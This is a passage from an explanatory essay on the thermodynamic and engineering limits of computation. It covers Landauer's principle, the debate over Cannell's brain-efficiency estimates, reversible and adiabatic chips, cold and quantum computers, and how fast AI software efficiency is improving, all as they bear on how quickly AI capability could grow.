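At room temperature, an energy barrier of 0.02 electronvolts, about the Landauer limit, gives an error nearly half the time. Raising the barrier to 0.1 electronvolts cuts the error rate to about 2%, and raising it to 1 electronvolt cuts it to about 1 in 6 × 10¹⁶. Cannell therefore takes 1 electronvolt, about 55 times the Landauer limit, as the realistic energy needed for a reliable bit, and 0.1 electronvolts for an unreliable bit that needs error correction.

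Even 1 electronvolt is slightly too low for a large chip. Cannell imagines a GPU (the kind of processor that runs most AI) that uses 1 watt in all and whose transistors each switch with a single electron at 1 volt. Together, the transistors would switch about 6 × 10¹⁸ times a second and, by the formula, make around a hundred errors a second. Cannell gives a figure of two errors a month, which would take about 1.5 electronvolts per switch. The extra energy is small because the energy needed grows only with the logarithm of the reliability.

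DaemonicSigil accepted that a reliable bit needs a high energy barrier but denied that erasing the bit has to turn all that energy into heat. A device can lower the barrier, reset the bit and raise the barrier again, recovering most of the energy it put in. Only kT ln 2 has to leave as heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, for the higher figure. DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank was assuming a machine that discards all the signal energy in that passage, and that he discusses recovering it in the next section.

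Cannell answered that kT ln 2 applies only to a useless erasure, one that takes infinitely long or fails half the time. He is right about the time, but by the formula in the previous section, an erasure that fails half the time has a minimum of zero, and kT ln 2 is the minimum for one that always succeeds. When DaemonicSigil worked through a physical model in *time and energy costs to erase a bit*, Cannell objected that it gave only the average energy over many trials, which is different from reliably erasing one particular bit. But the heat can vary from one erasure to the next even when each erasure is nearly certain to succeed. The experiment by Jun and colleagues shows this in practice, since their barrier was many times higher than the work a slow erasure took.

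Frank later joined the discussion and said he had been writing about conventional designs, which erase a bit by discarding the signal's energy. More elaborate procedures can get closer to kT ln 2, but they generally take longer, and most analyses leave out the energy needed to run the controls. In a laboratory test of Landauer's principle, the laser or electrodes use vastly more energy than the erasure. So DaemonicSigil is right about what thermodynamics requires, and 1 electronvolt is a fair estimate for a fast circuit that doesn't try to recover energy, like those in nearly every chip on sale.

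### Wires

Most of the volume of both brains and chips is wiring, and Cannell's estimate for wires does more than anything else to raise the limit towards the energy they actually use. He treats a wire as a row of the smallest possible devices, each about 1 nanometre long, the wavelength of an electron with 1 electronvolt of energy. Each device copies the bit from its neighbour, which takes 1 electronvolt if the bit is to be reliable. A millimetre of wire holds a million such devices, so carrying a bit that far takes a million electronvolts, or 160 femtojoules, which Cannell rounds to 100. With 0.1-electronvolt bits and elaborate error correction, the estimate falls to about 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre.

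Real chip wires use between 10 and 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, and Cannell concluded that they were nearly as efficient as they would ever be. The same rule, applied to a brain whose nerve fibres carry about 10 bits a second, gives roughly 1 watt for reliable signals and 0.1 watts for less reliable ones. These figures imply about a million kilometres of fibre. Cannell found that published estimates of the brain's actual signalling energy were within about a factor of ten of the 0.1 to 1 watt range.

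Thermodynamics sets no minimum energy for moving a bit. DaemonicSigil's example is a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy, and even the energy that set it moving can be recovered when it stops. Cannell had already made exceptions for light and superconducting wires, but he argued that light's wavelength is about a thousand times too long for the short connections inside a chip and that superconductors are impractical. DaemonicSigil agreed about light but saw no reason to dismiss superconductors, since some already work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. These objections concern engineering, so they are weaker than an argument from thermodynamics.

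In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), the physicist Steven Byrnes made a more damaging objection, because it concerns ordinary metal wires. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out clearly from the electrical noise. Chips use 500 millivolts for both. The energy needed to charge a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires use roughly 500,000 times more energy than they would at 0.7 millivolts.

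Closing that gap would take a transistor or similar device that responds to about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, including a microscopic voltage converter in front of each transistor and a tiny mechanical switch that carries hundreds of electron charges, so that a small voltage exerts a large force on it. Some exist as laboratory demonstrations. He thinks they break no physical law but isn't counting on any reaching commercial chips.

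Byrnes also rejected the picture of a wire as a chain of copying devices. Under Landauer's principle, copying a bit over an old one must dissipate energy because the two bits had four possible combinations beforehand and have only two afterwards. In a wire 100 micrometres long, the signal travels so fast that the voltage rises everywhere practically at once. The different parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no combinations are merged and the principle requires no dissipation.

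Cannell's model agrees with real chips because they happen to run at between half a volt and one volt. Cannell thought it almost impossible that the agreement was a coincidence. In the comments under *Brain Efficiency*, he converted his model into a capacitance of one electron charge per volt per wavelength, or 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre, which matched a commenter's rough estimate for a real wire. But the energies match only near 1 volt, because the energy of a charged wire falls with the square of the voltage, while Cannell's figure falls in proportion to the voltage. At 0.1 volts, a wire with this capacitance takes about 1.3 femtojoules per millimetre to charge, roughly a tenth of his minimum, and the fraction is even smaller at lower voltages.

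A commenter on Byrnes's post traced the model to a 2012 paper by the engineers Ralph Cavin, Victor Zhirnov and colleagues. The paper describes a hypothetical processor with switches packed as tightly as possible. Each switch has to pass its output to about four others, and the energy assigned to the wiring is for making those copies, not for carrying them over a distance. For longer wires, the same researchers use the standard capacitance formula, as Byrnes does.

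Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of CMOS limits described earlier, suggested testing Cannell's minimum by looking for an existing cable that beats it, and a commenter called spxtr worked out an example. A 100-metre coaxial cable, fed with 1 watt, loses about 0.9 watts as heat and can in theory carry 160 billion bits a second. That is about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lowest figure.

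Cannell replied that he regretted the word "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off between energy and size. Large conductors such as coaxial cables use little energy per bit, but they don't fit between transistors. He pointed out that nerves follow a similar pattern, with the thinnest fibres using about 100 femtojoules per bit per millimetre and thicker, insulated ones about 5. Cannell sees the similarity between the figures reached by evolution and by chip designers as evidence of a real barrier. It is some evidence about small wires at the voltages that present transistors and nerve cells use, but it doesn't show what would happen with a better switch.

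### What a synapse does

Cannell's estimate for synapses assumes that a synapse adjusts a signal according to the strength of the connection, much as an artificial neural network multiplies an input by a stored weight. The synapse is analog, so it uses an amount of charge instead of digits. If N charged particles carry the signal, the total varies randomly by about √N, so the synapse can distinguish roughly √N levels. To match 8 bits, or 256 levels, it needs about 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000, at a little under 0.1 electronvolts each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second, the whole brain would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

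The result depends heavily on the assumption of 8-bit precision. Cannell chose 8 bits partly because artificial networks seem to need 5 to 8 bits per weight to learn well. But he also cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits, which is 32 levels and takes only about 1,000 particles. That would cut the energy to about a sixtieth. He argues that synapses vary in precision, and that the few precise ones account for most of the energy.

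DaemonicSigil objected that nothing in physics requires analog multiplication. A digital device that takes in two 8-bit numbers and erases them needs at most 16 erasures at 0.02 electronvolts each, or 0.32 electronvolts, while Cannell's analog version needs about 6,000 electronvolts. Cannell called this "nonsense", arguing that it ignored the energy needed for reliable bits, the design of real multipliers and their wiring.

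If each of the multiplier's 120 or so switches uses 1 electronvolt, as Cannell assumes, and so does each of the ten minimal pieces of wire he allows per transistor, the multiplication takes about 1,300 electronvolts. That is 4,000 times DaemonicSigil's figure but only about a fifth of the 6,000 electronvolts for an analog synapse. So even on Cannell's assumptions, an analog synapse isn't the most energy-efficient way to multiply. But in his view a synapse also stores the weight and adjusts it as the brain learns, and he estimated that a digital circuit doing all of this would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors.

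Yudkowsky thought the conclusion failed a sanity check. By his count, about 10,000 molecules carry one signal across a synapse, and thousands of ions then cross the membrane to pass it along. The cell has to pump all of them back, and each of these movements is irreversible. He couldn't see how such a process came within three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency. Cannell answered that the numbers are high because an analog signal needs many particles to be precise. He said they are about right for a synapse that multiplies, remembers and learns, though they would be enormously wasteful if it did no more than a single logic gate.

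Even if each synapse is an efficient multiplier, the brain as a whole might perform far more multiplications than thinking requires. A commenter made this point by comparing synapses to the particles of a gas. Simulating a container of gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the gas isn't performing 10¹⁵ useful operations. Cannell replied that the same is true of a student's first clumsy neural network on a GPU, and that engineers still rate the GPU by the operations it can perform. That is a reasonable way to compare hardware, but it makes how much computation intelligence needs a question about software, on which Landauer's principle has no bearing.

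### Cannell's totals for brains and chips

Cannell's ranges for wires and synapses add up to a minimum of 0.2 to 2 watts for the whole brain. The brain uses about 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times that minimum. He concludes that the brain is probably within an order of magnitude or so of the limit "given its size", and within a few orders of magnitude of what a smaller brain could achieve with shorter wires. He thinks the brain is probably ten times wider than it needs to be, and at most a hundred times.

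Cannell argues that heat is the obstacle to shrinking the brain. If the brain could lose heat only by radiation, 10 watts would bring its small surface to over 90 °C, and a brain a tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin. Several commenters replied that neither brains nor chips cool themselves by radiation. Blood carries heat away so well that its temperature and the brain's differ by at most about 2.5 °C, and a machine could use colder liquid and pump it faster. One commenter added that, in Cannell's own model, a smaller brain would use less power because its wires would be shorter. Cannell doubted that cooling could keep up, because halving the width cuts the surface to a quarter but the heat from the wires only by half.

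For chips, Cannell starts from a hypothetical GPU with single-electron transistors, which would run on 1 watt. A real GPU in 2021 used about 100 watts for the same switching, because each transistor moved a few hundred electrons. But the ideal GPU would also need power for its wires, at perhaps ten minimal pieces of wire per transistor, which narrows the gap from two orders of magnitude to closer to one.

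This seems to contradict the six or seven orders of magnitude in the previous section because Cannell is measuring something different. His ideal GPU does "all the same logic at the same speed and error rates" as the real one. He holds the circuit design fixed and asks only how little energy each transistor could use to switch. A design that needs fewer switches for each multiplication, or that moves its data less, would not count as an improvement. Cannell himself considers GPUs badly designed for running neural networks. In a GPU, each connection weight has to travel some 3 centimetres from memory to the processor, whereas the brain stores each weight in the synapse that uses it. Reading all the weights of a brain-sized network a hundred times a second would therefore take a GPU about 300 kilowatts.

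Cannell's range of 10 to 100 also overlaps with Ho and colleagues' estimate that CMOS chips could still improve by a factor of 50 to 1,000, and it is compatible with the small gains in 16-bit efficiency since the H100. Cannell is therefore only a little more pessimistic about chips built with today's technology than others who have made careful estimates.

### The prize for checking the claims

In 2023 Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*. He was impressed by Cannell's analysis and puzzled that so few people discussed it. He offered the money for serious engagement with the technical claims, whichever side it favoured, and a reader offered to match it. The post drew over a hundred detailed comments, including Yudkowsky's exchange with Cannell.

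Gietelink Oldenziel announced the result that July in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*. Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes, who had all argued against Cannell or questioned him on the weak points, won $150 each. Cannell contributed part of the prize money. Gietelink Oldenziel had previously given a talk on Cannell's views but was now "much more skeptical" of them. He thought the model of wires as chains of devices was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

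He judged the contest as a self-described layman, so his verdict is weak evidence. The coaxial cable and the tracing of the wire model to its source are stronger evidence because anyone can check them. They refute the claim that physics requires 10 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, but they don't show how soon anyone will build a chip that uses much less energy.

### Two different limits

Most of the disagreement disappears once the estimates are in the same units. The table compares the 620,000 electronvolts the brain uses per synaptic operation with each proposed minimum.

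| What one operation would need | Electronvolts | Orders of magnitude below the brain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 erasures at about the Landauer limit (DaemonicSigil) | 0.32 | 6.3 |
| Yudkowsky's half-million, worked backwards | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| 120 switches at the Landauer limit | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| 120 switches at 1 electronvolt, plus wires | 1,300 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 analog charge carriers (Cannell) | 6,000–10,000 | 1.8–2.0 |

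If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second instead of 10¹⁴, every gap shrinks by one order of magnitude. The top three rows use the thermodynamic limit and differ by at most a factor of seven. The bottom two use a practical limit for fast devices that discard the energy of every signal. The difference of nearly three orders of magnitude between the two groups comes entirely from the energy needed for reliability and for wires.

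Yudkowsky's figure is sound when measured against the thermodynamic limit, which is the limit he named. FQXi, which funds research in fundamental physics, likewise describes the energy use of brains and computers in a grant summary as "much higher than ultimate thermodynamic costs". Cannell's figure is a reasonable estimate for irreversible hardware built from familiar kinds of parts, but he mistakenly presented it as a thermodynamic limit. When a commenter under DaemonicSigil's post called this shorthand misleading, Cannell agreed that he should at least say "limits for conventional computation".

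Cannell later argued that the concession changes little. If Yudkowsky meant that a practical machine could beat the brain by six orders of magnitude, Cannell said, he was wrong. If he meant a hypothetical reversible computer, he couldn't use the gap to argue for a sudden takeoff on existing hardware. Cannell's argument leaves out a third possibility, a machine that still erases bits but wastes much less energy doing so. Byrnes's low-voltage switches would be a step toward one, but Cannell is right that nobody can buy such a machine. He compared himself to a physicist checking whether a planned bomb test will ignite the atmosphere, who doesn't have to prove that no future weapon could.

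That comparison is evidence against a takeoff within days on the chips an AI already has. It is weaker evidence against a takeoff by an AI that spends months or years designing hardware, because better engineering can move practical limits, and the AI needs to overcome only one of them. Noosphere89's argument requires the brain to be close to a limit that no invention can move, and Cannell doesn't claim that it is.

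Even if the brain were at the practical limit, that would not cap intelligence, because the limit applies to computation per joule and a machine can use more power than the brain's 10 watts. That figure reflects how much food our ancestors could find and how large a head a baby can be born with. Byrnes noted that if an AI as capable as a person used a thousand times the power of a brain, its electricity would still cost much less per hour than his local minimum wage.

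More power can also increase speed. Cannell argues that nerve cells are slow because slowness saves energy, and that a brain-like computer with the same energy efficiency would use 10 watts at the brain's top rate of about 1,000 steps a second. At a million steps a second, it would use about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as one data-centre rack. If it could be kept cool, it would do a year of human thinking in about nine hours without being any more energy-efficient than the brain.

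## Reversible, cold and quantum computers

Landauer's principle applies only to erasures, so a computer that erased very little would have a very small minimum energy per operation. Noosphere89's premise that computers stay irreversible is therefore a forecast about engineering. Cooling could also lower this minimum, since kT ln 2 falls with the temperature.

### Running a computation backwards

Landauer considered a computer that never deletes anything, but gave up on the idea because he saw that it would have to keep a record of every step and that the records would soon fill its memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025). Charles Bennett, a younger colleague at IBM, found a solution in 1973. The machine runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs the calculation backwards until the records are gone.

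This works only if every step is reversible. ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains that a reversible gate needs as many outputs as inputs. Different inputs must also give different outputs. An AND gate doesn't meet these conditions, but the Toffoli gate does, and it can also compute AND. It takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate a second time restores the original bits.

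Suppose a computer has to work out whether three bits, a, b and c, are all 1. It uses two scratch bits, s and t, and an answer bit, r, which all start at 0. If a, b and c are in fact all 1, the bits change like this:

| Step | s | t | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1. Flip s if a and b are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip t if s and c are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Copy the answer: flip r if t is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
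| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scratch bits return to 0 whatever the inputs were, so the computer can use them again. An ordinary computer would reset them by erasing them. Here no information is lost, because at each backward step the other bits still determine what value the scratch bit had. The copy in step 3 has no minimum energy requirement either, because r was known to be 0 beforehand.

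Bennett's method takes about twice as long as an ordinary computation, and until the backward run begins, the memory has to hold a record of every step. For a long computation, the memory is the bigger problem. In 1989 Bennett published a version that needs far less. The machine saves its state after the first segment of the computation, runs the second segment and saves again, then reruns the first segment backwards to remove the first saved state. That makes three runs to advance two segments. The machine can then treat each such pair as a single longer segment and apply the same procedure to it. With ten levels of this, it gets through 1,024 segments with at most 11 saved states, but it needs 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs, about 58 times as many as running each segment once. Keeping a few more saved states brings the time down again.

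### Circuits that take their charge back

A reversible program would save almost nothing on an ordinary chip, which turns the charge on its wires into heat whether or not the program discards information. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, sets out the arithmetic. Charging a wire of capacitance C from a fixed supply at voltage V wastes ½CV², however large or small the resistance, and draining it wastes the other half. An adiabatic circuit instead uses a supply whose voltage rises gradually over a time T, so that the wire never lags far behind. The current is then CV/T, and if it flows through a resistance R for a time T, the heat is

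(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

When the supply's voltage falls again, the charge flows back into the supply. If the voltage ramp takes 100 times RC, charging the wire wastes 1% of CV², a fiftieth of the ordinary loss.

The saving comes entirely from running slowly. Halving the speed halves the energy per operation, so the chip's power falls to a quarter. Hannah Earley, who co-founded the London company Vaire Computing to build reversible chips, told FirstPrinciples that twice as many chips at half the speed do the same work for half the power. This suits AI because companies already spread its computations over many processors. But by the same rule, cutting energy use a hundredfold takes a hundred times as many chips. This would help an AI developer with spare chips and too little electricity, but not one short of chips.

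There is also a limit to how slow a circuit can usefully be. Thornton adds two terms to the loss:

energy per cycle = (RC/T) × CV² + a fixed residue + leakage power × T

As the circuit slows down, the first term shrinks and the last one grows, so the total is lowest where the two are equal. The fixed residue depends on the design. In simulations of one type of adiabatic gate on a 16-nanometre process, *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) found three sources of this residue, one of them previously unreported.

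Adiabatic circuits need reversible logic because they can return charge to the supply only while they still hold the information about which wires are charged. Once a circuit has lost that information, it has to dump the charge and lose the full CV², which Thornton puts at about a million times kT ln 2. This reason for using reversible logic has little to do with Landauer's limit, and it means that reversible logic starts to save energy about six orders of magnitude above that limit.

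### What the test chips have achieved

According to *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (DeBenedictis, 2026), about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips since the 1990s. Many worked as expected, but none led to a chip complex enough to sell. Michael Frank, whose work came up in the argument about the brain, worked on an early project at MIT as a doctoral student. He later led research at Sandia National Laboratories, which designed a family of transistor circuits it calls perfectly adiabatic. He now works at Vaire.

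Vaire tested its first chip, Ice River, in August 2025. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that it used about 30% less energy than a regular chip for the same computation. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an on-board power supply that recovers the energy. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the recovery factor as the energy that drives the logic in each cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. This ratio is 1 for an ordinary chip. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which retells a report in EE Times, gives factors of 1.77 for a bank of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. The fraction of energy recovered is 1 minus 1 over the factor, which is 44% for the capacitors and 29% for the adder, and the adder's figure agrees with the one in Science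 News.

Simulations had predicted a factor of 2. Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the small team had focused on the power supply and deliberately kept the logic simple, with only adders and shift registers. A second chip was to focus on the logic. In September 2026 Vaire's website listed several new articles about the company but no measurements from a second chip.

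Ice River improved on an ordinary circuit by a factor of 1.41, which is about what ordinary AI chips gain in a single year. The ordinary circuit was made with a 22-nanometre process, which is more than a decade old. Vaire planned Ice River as one of a series of test chips, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*.

DeBenedictis blames the power supply for the failure to scale up. A reversible chip moves about as much energy as the ordinary chip it replaces, so it saves energy only if the supply can recover nearly all of what it delivers, up to a billion times a second. The supply does this with an inductor, which stores energy while current flows through it. An inductor's Q is 2π times the energy it stores divided by the energy it loses per cycle. One with a Q of 100 loses about 6% each cycle, which limits the recovery factor to roughly 16 even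 if the logic is perfect. A recovery factor of 1,000 would take a Q of about 6,300.

DeBenedictis proposes inductors made of superconducting film, which lose very little energy and store more of it in the same area. By his calculation, a single layer would be enough for an existing quantum-computer control chip that uses at most 165 milliwatts. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor from the generation before Rubin, would need hundreds. Still, he told Science News that Vaire was "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

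So Noosphere89's pessimism looks reasonable for the next few years, but it is much harder to defend as a forecast up to 2100, particularly if AI systems do the engineering. For example, designers have mostly laid out adiabatic circuits by hand, but Thornton's program, which he developed with the help of an AI agent, automates part of that work. It turns an ordinary circuit design into a reversible one and then looks for versions that use less energy. Thornton expects reversible circuits to take over highly repetitive work, including the arithmetic in accelerators, while conventional logic handles control. He doesn't expect general-purpose reversible processors.

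### Noise, errors and size

Reversible circuits are bulky. Most types send every signal together with its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and the ramped power supply takes up space too. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) thought the considerable overhead had kept adiabatic logic, which engineers had known about for more than 20 years, out of wide use. The usual reply is that cooler chips can sit closer together, perhaps stacked in three dimensions, but the buyer still has to pay for the extra silicon.

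Another objection is that noise builds up. An ordinary gate cleans up its input by discarding the old signal and producing a fresh one. A reversible machine can't discard noise so easily. This is fatal to some theoretical designs, such as a computer made of colliding billiard balls, in which every collision magnifies small errors in direction. Adiabatic chips are much less vulnerable because the power supply pulls each wire towards one of two fixed voltages in every cycle. Long chains of transistors weaken the signal, so designers typically use only two to four in a row.

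Hanninen and colleagues also point out that the signal's energy must stay well above the noise, which sets a lower limit on the circuit's losses. But a circuit loses only part of the signal's energy, and better energy recovery makes that part smaller.

Some errors will still occur, and correcting them erases bits, because the machine eventually has to clear its record of what went wrong. If a gate fails once in a million operations, that record contains only about 2 × 10⁻⁵ bits per operation, because nearly every entry is "no error". The minimum energy for clearing it is nearly 50,000 times less than for erasing one bit per operation. Error correction therefore sets a very low minimum energy use for reversible computing, which falls further as the gates become more reliable. Reaching that minimum would require correction circuits that are themselves reversible. Slides from Sandia National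 Laboratories call the remaining challenges "difficult (not insurmountable!)", which is fair as far as the physics goes.

### Cold computers

At 4.2 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium, kT ln 2 is 4.0 × 10⁻²³ joules, about 71 times less than at room temperature. But on Earth, a refrigerator has to pump the heat from the cold computer into warm surroundings. The second law sets a minimum for the work this takes. To move an amount of heat Q from temperature T_cold to T_warm, it is

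W = Q × (T_warm − T_cold) / T_cold

A refrigerator that uses work W to remove heat Q from a cold computer releases Q + W into the surroundings. For a perfect refrigerator, this total equals Q × T_warm/T_cold. If Q is kT_cold ln 2, the Landauer minimum for erasing one bit at T_cold, the total is kT_warm ln 2, which is the minimum for erasing it at T_warm, so cooling the computer saves no energy. At liquid-helium temperature, real refrigerators typically use several hundred joules for each joule they remove, where a perfect one would use 70.

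A computer in deep space could run without the refrigerator, but cold objects radiate very little heat. At 10 kelvin, a square metre of surface radiates about half a milliwatt, so a one-megawatt computer would need a radiator of about 1,800 square kilometres.

Cooling can still help in practice because present chips waste most of their energy charging wires to voltages far above the noise. In a superconductor, a steady current meets no resistance, and the low noise at 4 kelvin lets devices work with much weaker signals. Cooling also helps ordinary transistors. DeBenedictis assumes that cold ones can run at 0.4 volts instead of 1, which would cut the switching energy to about a sixth. Engineers have also combined superconducting and adiabatic logic in a type of circuit called the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron. According to Thornton, it has better open-source design tools than any other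 adiabatic technology.

*Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how little energy a superconducting device can use. The device was a vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. The vortex could sit in either of two spots a few nanometres apart, which would stand for 0 and 1. The researchers pushed it back and forth with an alternating current, tracked it with a magnetic microscope, and calculated the work from how far its motion lagged behind the push. This method can't measure an erasure, so they simulated one using the film's properties. The simulated erasure used about five times the Landauer limit at 150,000 operations a second, and they expect about ten times the limit at 250 million.

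Five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the limit at room temperature. If the refrigerator uses 500 joules for each joule it removes, the total rises to 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Amir (2026) points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that the refrigerator considerably shrinks the bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. On these assumptions, the advantage would be about 2,000-fold. That is still a large gain, but the estimate covers only the work done on the vortex and leaves out the equipment a working memory would need to drive the vortex and read its position.

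### Quantum computers and the limits of matter

Bennett's machine, the Toffoli gate and Ice River are all reversible and classical, so the 2022 post was wrong to treat quantum computers as the only known reversible machines. Quantum computers are reversible for only part of each run. Every operation between preparing the quantum bits and measuring them can be undone, but setting those bits to a known state at the start erases whatever they held before, and quantum error correction has to reset some of them repeatedly. Quantum computers also offer large speed-ups only for particular kinds of problem, such as factoring numbers or simulating molecules, whereas classical reversible chips could run any program.

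Noosphere89 thought that reversible machines would instead run into the Margolus–Levitin bound. It comes from quantum mechanics and limits how quickly any physical system can change. If a system's average energy is E above its lowest possible energy, it needs at least πħ/2E to pass from one state to another that is perfectly distinguishable from it. It can therefore perform at most

2E / πħ operations per second

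In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to a one-kilogram computer. If all of its mass counts as energy, E = mc² gives 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the bound is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

To reach that figure, the computer would have to turn its entire mass into radiation at hundreds of millions of degrees and contain the radiation while it calculated. In real computers, nearly all the energy given by E = mc² is in atomic nuclei and does no computing. Even the energy that does represent data is used far below the bound. According to the formula, a bit held with one electronvolt could change about 10¹⁵ times a second, but AI chips run at about two billion cycles a second because heat, wiring and errors limit their speed long before quantum mechanics does.

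The post's figure of 35 orders of magnitude between the two limits also compares unlike quantities. Landauer's limit gives the maximum number of erasures for each joule a computer uses up. The Margolus–Levitin bound gives the maximum number of operations per second for each joule a computer contains, which it can keep for as long as it runs.

### Bits learned per joule

There is a recent argument that even reversible and quantum computers can't escape Landauer's limit altogether. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose two measures of efficiency. One is the number of bits a system learns about the structure of its environment per joule. The other is how much control it gains over its environment per joule, also in bits. The ceiling applies to learning. If a system gives off heat Q at temperature T while its own entropy changes by ΔS, the information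 it gains is at most

(ΔS + Q/T) / (k ln 2) bits

Over a full cycle, in which the system ends with as much free memory as it started with, ΔS is zero. The system can then learn at most 1/(kT ln 2) bits per joule, one for each erasure that Landauer's limit allows. Intuitively, a system with finite memory must eventually erase old information to learn something new.

The result depends on counting the energy used over the whole cycle. A machine with an endless supply of blank memory from outside could learn without erasing anything, and the number of bits it learned per joule would have no upper limit. But producing the blank memory takes energy, which also has to be counted. Similarly, a quantum computer looks exempt only if the count leaves out the energy for preparing, measuring and resetting its quantum bits.

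Takahashi and Hayashi describe their numbers as relative to a benchmark, and other researchers prefer different measures. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) lists several, including goal-directed work per unit of irreversible information and a ratio of watts to intelligence.

More importantly for takeoff, the ceiling applies to bits learned, and learning one bit can take any number of operations. For a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters, trained on 15 trillion words or word fragments of about 17 bits each, erasing all the parameters and training data once at the Landauer limit would take less than a millionth of a joule. The training run of 10²⁶ operations described earlier would take about three million joules on irreversible chips running at the Landauer limit. A perfect reversible computer could avoid nearly all of that energy use and still stay within the bound on learning.

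## How much better software could get on the same hardware

Noosphere89's first premise, that there is a fixed rate of exchange between intelligence and computation, holds only if the capability gained per erasure, *a*, stays constant. Landauer's principle doesn't require *a* to be constant, as the example of adding up the numbers to a million showed, so whether the premise holds depends on how much better software can get.

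### A multiplication with fewer steps

The schoolbook way to multiply two two-digit numbers takes four small multiplications. For 47 × 86, they are 4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6. In 1960 the Soviet mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to do it with three:

- 4 × 8 = 32
- 7 × 6 = 42
- (4 + 7) × (8 + 6) = 154

Subtracting 32 and 42 from 154 leaves 80, which is the sum of the two missing products. The answer is 32 hundreds, 80 tens and 42 ones, or 4,042.

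For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half and keeps halving the pieces. Every doubling of the length triples the number of small multiplications instead of quadrupling it. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about a million small multiplications the old way and 59,000 the new way, or 18 times fewer. With a million digits, the same chip has to do about 300 times fewer. Karatsuba's method also needs extra additions, which cancel the saving for short numbers, so the benefit depends on the size of the problem, as seems to be true of many improvements in AI.

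### How fast the computation needed has fallen

Researchers usually measure progress in AI software by how much less computation it takes each year to train a model to a fixed level of performance. In 2024, Anson Ho and his colleagues fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models and estimated that the computation needed fell by a factor of about three each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

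Later estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach each of a series of performance levels. That minimum fell by a median of 16-fold a year, and by 60-fold in a subjectively weighted average. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead fits a model of how performance depends on computation and software quality. It estimates a four- to fivefold yearly gain within two families of Meta's LLaMA models, with uncertainty intervals that start at one- or twofold and reach up to tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's prediction error 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

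Running finished models has become cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices of open-weight models. Any company can offer these models, so competition should keep their prices close to costs. After adjusting for falling hardware prices, it attributes a gain of about threefold a year to better algorithms, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) reviews the evidence on how fast better software makes training more efficient. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. This estimate includes the later stages of training that teach a model to reason. By comparison, the energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year.

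Ho doesn't trust any of the exact figures. Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, and the trend for a given performance level often depends on a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 240-million-fold. Ho's 2024 model assumed that all companies had equally good software at any given time, and a critic calculated that this could make its growth rate up to nine times too high. Some small models also learn from the output of larger ones, and the estimates usually leave out the computation that went into the larger models.

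Ho also found the cumulative gain implausible. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a tenfold improvement each year would make its software about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are not very different.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

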